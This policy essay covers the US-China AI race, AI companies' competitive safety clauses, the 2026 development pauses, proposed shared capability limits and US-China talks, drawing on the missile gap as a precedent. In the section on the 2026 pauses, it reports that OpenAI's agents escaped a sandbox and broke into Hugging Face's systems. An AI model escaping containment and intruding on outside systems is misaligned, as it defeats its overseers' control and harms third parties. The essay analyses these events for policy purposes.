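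Three quarters of the danger in Gan's full-speed case comes in the last three months, when AI is improving fastest. A country that used up its lead early, by releasing more products or working on the wrong safety problem, would have none left when it was most useful.

A lead is also hard to keep. Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the Manhattan Project despite the security at Los Alamos. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that AI developers shouldn't put off safety research until just before they build powerful AI, because leaks would keep their rivals close and leave very little time for it.

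Even a short lead clearly helps with one kind of safety, which is securing software. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described a "defenders window", a limited period when frontier AI can help defenders before similar models become widely available. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. A few months are enough to repair a lot of software, but probably not enough to learn how to control an AI that is smarter than its developers.

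### Promises that depend on rivals

Several AI companies have written policies specifying which safeguards they will put in place before they train or release a dangerous model. Some of these policies let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor doesn't have similar ones.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to a risk that already existed. It would also have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, saying it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

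The reasoning is sound for a single decision by one company. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's model, strict limits on a second model won't stop many attacks. But a clause like this can also start what Armstrong and colleagues call a ratchet, in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others. If every company promises only to be a bit safer than the least careful one, that company sets the standard for all of them. Neither clause depended on the competitor's nationality, so a careless release by DeepSeek could trigger either one as easily as a careless release by Meta.

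Anthropic loosened its policy further in February 2026. According to TIME, it dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That condition is almost exactly the argument that a lead makes greater safety possible.

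The evidence that competition has affected releases comes mostly from journalists and former staff. In May 2024 OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model a day before Google's annual developer conference, and The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites safety researchers who left companies such as OpenAI in 2024, complaining that the companies put commercial deadlines ahead of safety. These accounts are good evidence that tests were hurried, but they don't show that more time would have changed a decision, and GPT-4o caused no catastrophe.

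### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their working environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The company stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after an agent got out of a sandbox, a sealed-off training environment. OpenAI said this pause came "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

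That same month, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported the idea, and that over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking Washington to back international work on the tools needed to do this. Critics warned that government intervention could mostly protect the profits of leading companies.

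Anthropic then slowed down without an accident to prompt it. On November 30 it disclosed that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects its weights from theft, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic loses some time by waiting, but better security also helps protect the American lead.

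Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 staff to safety work and that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". Six weeks is about two thirds of the lead if the lead is the 64-day gap with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but about a fifth if it is Mahmood's seven months.

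These decisions are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company can risk stopping. They fit Fudenberg and Koh's model better, because in that model a leader that gets too far beyond what is safe has reason to wait. Anthropic had the best public model on Artificial Analysis's index when it announced its delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says that the size of the risk depends on what developers choose to do.

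But the pauses were short. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and both of its pauses came after it lost control of its own agents. Gan's model suggests that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all companies, because its rivals slow down only partly.

### Limits that every lab would share

A few hours after Anthropic's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. They argued that careful companies need shared rules so that others don't leave them behind. Armstrong and colleagues had described this problem 13 years earlier.

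They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about what comes next is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although he accepted that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Under the 2013 model, sharing that information would be a danger, but companies can't agree on a limit without telling each other how close they are to it.

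Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he pointed out that perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to write code, solve scientific problems and behave well. A limit on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy to game, and push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead.

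DeepSeek's R1 illustrates Kaplan's point. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with cheap extra training, so a perplexity limit that allowed V3 would also have allowed R1. The companies could add other tests to the limit, but each would give them more to argue about.

Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that broke it. A company that expects to reach the limit last loses least by agreeing to it, while one about to pass it has the most to gain from a lenient definition. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could also violate antitrust law unless Congress allowed it.

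On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the audits to reduce some risks without slowing the race, since each company still gains as much as before by going faster. In his model, requiring every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. A common limit on the share used to make AI more capable would cut the risk to about 4 percent.

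### Pressure from China and pressure at home

Most known cases of AI companies rushing involve competition with other American companies, although people in Congress who say America can't slow down usually cite China. OpenAI timed GPT-4o's release to compete with Google, and when it complained of a competitive disadvantage in September, its closest competitors were Anthropic and Google. The clearest case of Chinese pressure came in January 2025, when Altman responded to DeepSeek's R1 by saying OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

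Gan's theoretical model, in which three companies race each other with no foreign competitor, supports the same point. The companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interests. If that is even roughly right, a lead over China won't add much safety by itself, because American companies would use it up competing with each other. They need a reason to use the lead for safety, such as a law that binds them all.

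Gan finds that if all companies published every discovery immediately, they would slow down to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, because none could get ahead. But he notes that actual open-weight releases come late and leave things out, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. A policy that used publication to slow the American race would therefore also shorten the American lead.

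Chinese competition still limits how long American companies could hold back. Under a common American rule, they could slow down for about as long as their lead over China lasts without falling behind. By current estimates, that lead is two to ten months, depending on the kind of ability, and chip controls might lengthen it. The common rule in Gan's model would add 51 months, far longer than the United States could take on its own and still be ahead, so most of the benefit would depend on China slowing down too.

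A member of Congress who takes both dangers seriously therefore has reason to support one rule for every American developer, and to be suspicious when a company cites China as a reason to have no rule. Anthropic announced its six-week delay less than a month after Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowed the gap to 64 days. If one company could risk waiting that long at such a time, with no guarantee that OpenAI or Google would do the same, all of them could probably risk it together.

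## What the framing does to relations with China

American AI companies can slow down together only until China catches up, so a longer pause would need China's agreement. Critics of the race framing argue that it makes such an agreement harder to reach and might push China into a race it has not joined. Defenders of the framing reply that the two countries were rivals long before anyone in Congress talked about an AI race.

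### How a belief can start a race

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma, in which one government arms because it is afraid and its rival, unable to tell fear from a plan to attack, arms too. In 1978 Robert Jervis added that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI fits the second condition closely. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or help a spy exploit them, and a data centre looks the same from above whether it is used for defence or attack.

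The outcome can then depend on what each government believes about the other. Suppose a government assigns these values to the four possibilities, where racing means building AI as fast as it can with few precautions.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This government would most like both countries to hold back. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 on average and racing is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, so it holds back. If it then hears many speeches about winning and lowers its estimate to 60 percent, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races. Its rival sees this and races as well, which confirms both governments' fears even though neither wanted to race.

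The result depends on giving racing alone a value of 3. If the value were 5, a government would gain most by racing alone and would race whatever it expected its rival to do. Speeches would then make no difference, and holding back would be a mistake unless someone could enforce an agreement to hold back. People who disagree about race framing mostly disagree about which value is right for Beijing.

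### The missile gap

Congress has badly misjudged a race before. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik on a version of it that October. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that a year after deploying their first few ICBMs, the Soviets could have about 100, and 500 within another year or two. The agencies were estimating what Soviet factories could produce, and had not seen the missiles. That distinction was soon lost, much as it was with China's 2030 goal. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that by 1961 the Soviets would have 1,000 ICBMs and the United States 70.

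Democrats used the missile gap against President Eisenhower. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, held hearings on missiles and satellites within two months of Sputnik. John F. Kennedy warned the Senate about the gap in August 1958 and campaigned on it in 1960. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, relied partly on information from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who now worked for Convair, the maker of America's Atlas missile. Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, because U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union and found hardly any missile sites, but he wouldn't reveal the flights.

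| Who made the estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Joseph Alsop, 1958 | 1,000 |
| US Air Force, August 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 |
| US Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 |
| National estimate after satellite photographs, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number | About 4 |

The highest official figure came from the Air Force, which ran America's ICBMs, and the lowest came from the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money.

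Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that he had found no missile gap. The next month, Kennedy still asked Congress for ten more missile submarines and for the capacity to build ICBMs faster. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles. McNamara said that year that the country wouldn't have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The Soviets, who were behind, put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and passed the United States in ICBMs by about 1970. They would probably have built many missiles anyway, but historians generally count their shortage of ICBMs among the reasons for the Cuban deployment, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

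The comparison with AI holds in several ways. Politicians treated an estimate of what a rival could do as a prediction of what it would do, a contractor that stood to gain sales helped them, and the spending outlasted the claim. The rival also encouraged the mistake. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages, and China's State Council has announced, in milder terms, that its AI will reach world-leading levels.

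But Chinese AI rivals American AI much more closely than Soviet missiles rivaled American ones. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it, and most members of Congress say that America is ahead rather than behind. The uncertainty now is mostly about what China intends and what it could do by 2030, and satellite photographs can't settle either question. Missiles also had no commercial market, whereas American companies would build a lot of AI even if China had none. Exaggerating the Chinese threat would therefore waste less money on useless equipment than the missile gap did, but the mistake would be harder to discover.

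### Three dangers and a fiction

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI would expose the United States to three dangers. One is losing, since a race has at most one winner. But a country that doesn't race can lose too, so this danger is a reason not to race only if racing would make China go faster.

Racing could also lead to war. It would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A government that feared it was falling behind might let computers decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each go to war expecting to win. And a government that saw its rival's AI improving itself very quickly might attack while it still could. The paper gives good reasons to doubt this last possibility: leaders may dismiss superintelligence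 as science fiction, a cyberattack may not stop a rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. A crisis over Taiwan seems more likely to lead to war, since the two countries already disagree about the island's status and the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Rendall and colleagues worry most that people will lose control of AI. A race would leave less time for safety research and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work on it together. They cite *Superintelligence Strategy*, which draws a comparison between the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" and officials who might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because they find losing to China unacceptable.

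They don't think China is racing yet, but, drawing on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, they warn that it could feel compelled to start if the narrative takes hold. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that race rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners and raise the risk of conflict, while accepting that it reflected real changes in strategy. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The story is dangerous because if Americans race against a Chinese programme that doesn't exist, Chinese leaders have a reason to start one.

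Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument about a state race to superintelligence is well supported, since Beijing's published policies emphasise using AI and barely mention AGI. The argument doesn't cover the wider rivalry. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition in 2017, before most of the American speeches, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba say, without prompting from Congress, that they want superintelligence.

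American policy has become more focused on China. Paul Triolo, who helped translate China's 2017 AI plan, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022 a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry about China in particular, which led to the first broad chip controls. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tougher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan.

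In the autumn of 2025, the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later, Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need. Each government had reacted to the other, as a security dilemma predicts, but both suspended their measures after Trump and Xi met at the end of October.

### The case against arms control

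Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that the technology race results from politics. In their view, the United States and China want different world orders and AI is a means of getting them, so softer language in Washington wouldn't remove the reason to compete.

They also think China would sign an AI treaty intending to cheat. American courts would make American companies comply, they argue, while the Communist Party could make sure Chinese companies didn't. Even a treaty that both sides kept would favour China, in their view, because China is behind in models and chips and would gain from anything that slowed the United States. In the terms of the table above, they put the value of racing alone at 5 for Beijing.

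Dodge and Hochberg also argue that compliance with an AI agreement would be hard to check, because a single model might do legal work, write phishing emails and help design proteins all in one day, with nothing for an inspector to see. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of their paper that contains this argument.) They note that Germany broke the arms limits in the Treaty of Versailles and that the Soviet Union also had a poor record of compliance. Another example, which they don't mention, is the huge secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

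But arms control has also worked. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases. Missiles are much easier to count than the uses of an AI model, so this success only partly answers the objection.

The paper is less convincing about compute. Dodge and Hochberg write that processing time isn't suited to inspections or ceilings, but they would deny China compute through strict controls on chips and cloud services. If American officials can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, inspectors allowed into a data centre could probably count the chips there. Counting wouldn't show what the chips were doing, so a limit on the size of data centres would be easier to check than a limit on what models can do. However, Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people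 build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

Dodge and Hochberg also dismiss international AI governance in general as "a diversion at best". Their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. Cheating matters when a treaty makes a country give up something valuable, but America gives up very little by setting up an emergency telephone line, even if China never uses it.

### What the two governments have done

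In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit. The declaration recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recount in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In 2024 both countries backed a United Nations resolution on AI, their officials held talks in Geneva, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. China did not join the governments' statement at a summit in Seoul that year, though the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the companies' pledges.

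Official talks then lapsed. The next were not due until September 2026 and would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

By then, talking to Chinese experts had become politically risky. On April 29, 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, held an event at the Capitol about losing control of AI, with two Chinese speakers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Xue accepted that the geopolitical rivalry was real but proposed "safe zones" for cooperation on safety, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already criticised Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to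 regulate AI". A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's proposal a dangerous "fantasy", according to Pekingnology, a newsletter about China. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, according to *House Intel chair calls Sanders a national security threat* on the summary site Particle News.

According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down with each other. Fifteen days after the event, Bessent was in Beijing with Trump and announced that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking".

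Bessent described a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists. The senators Semafor interviewed didn't split along party lines. Republican James Lankford supported the talks and Democrat Andy Kim was open to them, but Democrat Richard Blumenthal feared that China would use them to steal intellectual property.

In September Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents when Xi visited Washington that week, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The governments also created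 a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That goes well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But the account comes only from Bessent, who didn't define "major" or mention any way to check compliance. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

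The United States repeatedly introduced new restrictions within about two weeks of these agreements. It tightened its chip controls two weeks before Bletchley, restricted memory chips about two weeks after the nuclear agreement, and announced its rule on renting chips abroad three days before the meeting in Shenzhen. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the latest restrictions could strain the détente. They may be right, but so far restrictions have not stopped the two governments from agreeing on small things.

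On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access through apps or websites. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that it wanted to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

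The draft weakens one of Rendall and colleagues' arguments. In a paper also from October, they cite the lack of the secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race as evidence that no AI race is under way. China is now introducing some controls, but it exempts public technology and remains far more open about AI than either side was about nuclear weapons.

It's harder to tell whether Beijing is reacting to Washington or acting for its own reasons. In August 2020 it restricted exports of recommendation algorithms, probably in reaction to Trump's move three weeks earlier against TikTok, whose Chinese owner depends on such an algorithm. The new draft resembles American controls, but Beijing would want to protect its AI anyway if it thinks the technology has become valuable.

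### Whether the talks depend on an American lead

Bessent told CNBC in May that Washington could have "wholesome discussions" with Beijing "because we are in the lead", as quoted in *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). On this view, the race framing helps diplomacy because China negotiates only with a country that is ahead of it. Before the September summit, Chinese state media said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times (2026)). Officials on both sides have reason to tell their own public that the other side came to the talks out of weakness.

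American models were probably further ahead in 2023 and 2024, when the two governments managed one round of talks and the statement on nuclear weapons. They have agreed on more since May 2026, with Chinese models often only a few months behind. This is weak evidence against the argument that an American lead makes China willing to negotiate, because there are few cases and the US had two very different presidents. But China was already willing to talk in 2023, so the larger change in 2026 seems to have been in Washington.

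New dangers explain that change better than a lead does. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Five weeks later, Bessent wanted to keep the most powerful models from nonstate actors. In August OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the next month Bessent proposed incident alerts. The timing doesn't prove that the dangers caused the change, and Trump also wanted better trade relations, but the subjects of the talks closely match the dangers.

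America's lead in AI may matter more to politics in Washington. An official who says America is winning can talk to Beijing without looking weak. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and works with conservative audiences, told Axios that Washington must talk to China about AI "from a position of strength". Sanders rejects the race framing, so he lacked that protection against looking weak. The framing may therefore have made it easier for Trump to hold talks and harder for anyone else to propose them.

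The race framing has also kept the pace of AI development off the agenda of the talks, though it hasn't prevented them. The two governments have discussed incident alerts, testing practices, nonstate actors and human control of weapons, all of which leave each country free to build AI as fast as it can. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's appeal doesn't commit Chinese companies to slow down either.

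### Where interests overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues have made the most systematic search for common ground between the US and China. They collected 44 policy and company documents from the two countries, read them in the original languages, and marked each passage that discussed a risk of AI or a way of governing it. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Both countries' documents include concerns about unreliable systems and about users not knowing enough about the AI they use. They also found agreement on involving many kinds of organisation in governance and on using AI to improve safety.

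These results are encouraging but dated. The researchers gathered the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from Biden's order on AI, which Trump later revoked. Two governments can also describe a risk in similar words when neither is willing to accept limits because of it.

Experts interviewed by Lim and Kok (2026) for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* named cybersecurity and crisis management as areas for cooperation. Both are promising because they require little trust. Hospitals in both countries may run the same software, and neither government wants to start a crisis by mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other. Scientists from both countries have met unofficially in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a meeting in Beijing, they proposed red lines that no AI should cross, including copying itself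 without permission and deceiving regulators. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sanders asked Trump and Xi to let scientists work on such red lines.

Rendall and colleagues think research on controlling AI is the best subject for cooperation, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States could publish AI safety methods in the same way, without a treaty or inspections. But some of these methods, such as training on human ratings, also make AI more useful, whereas permissive action links don't make warheads more powerful. American officials would therefore have to decide for each method whether it was safe to share.
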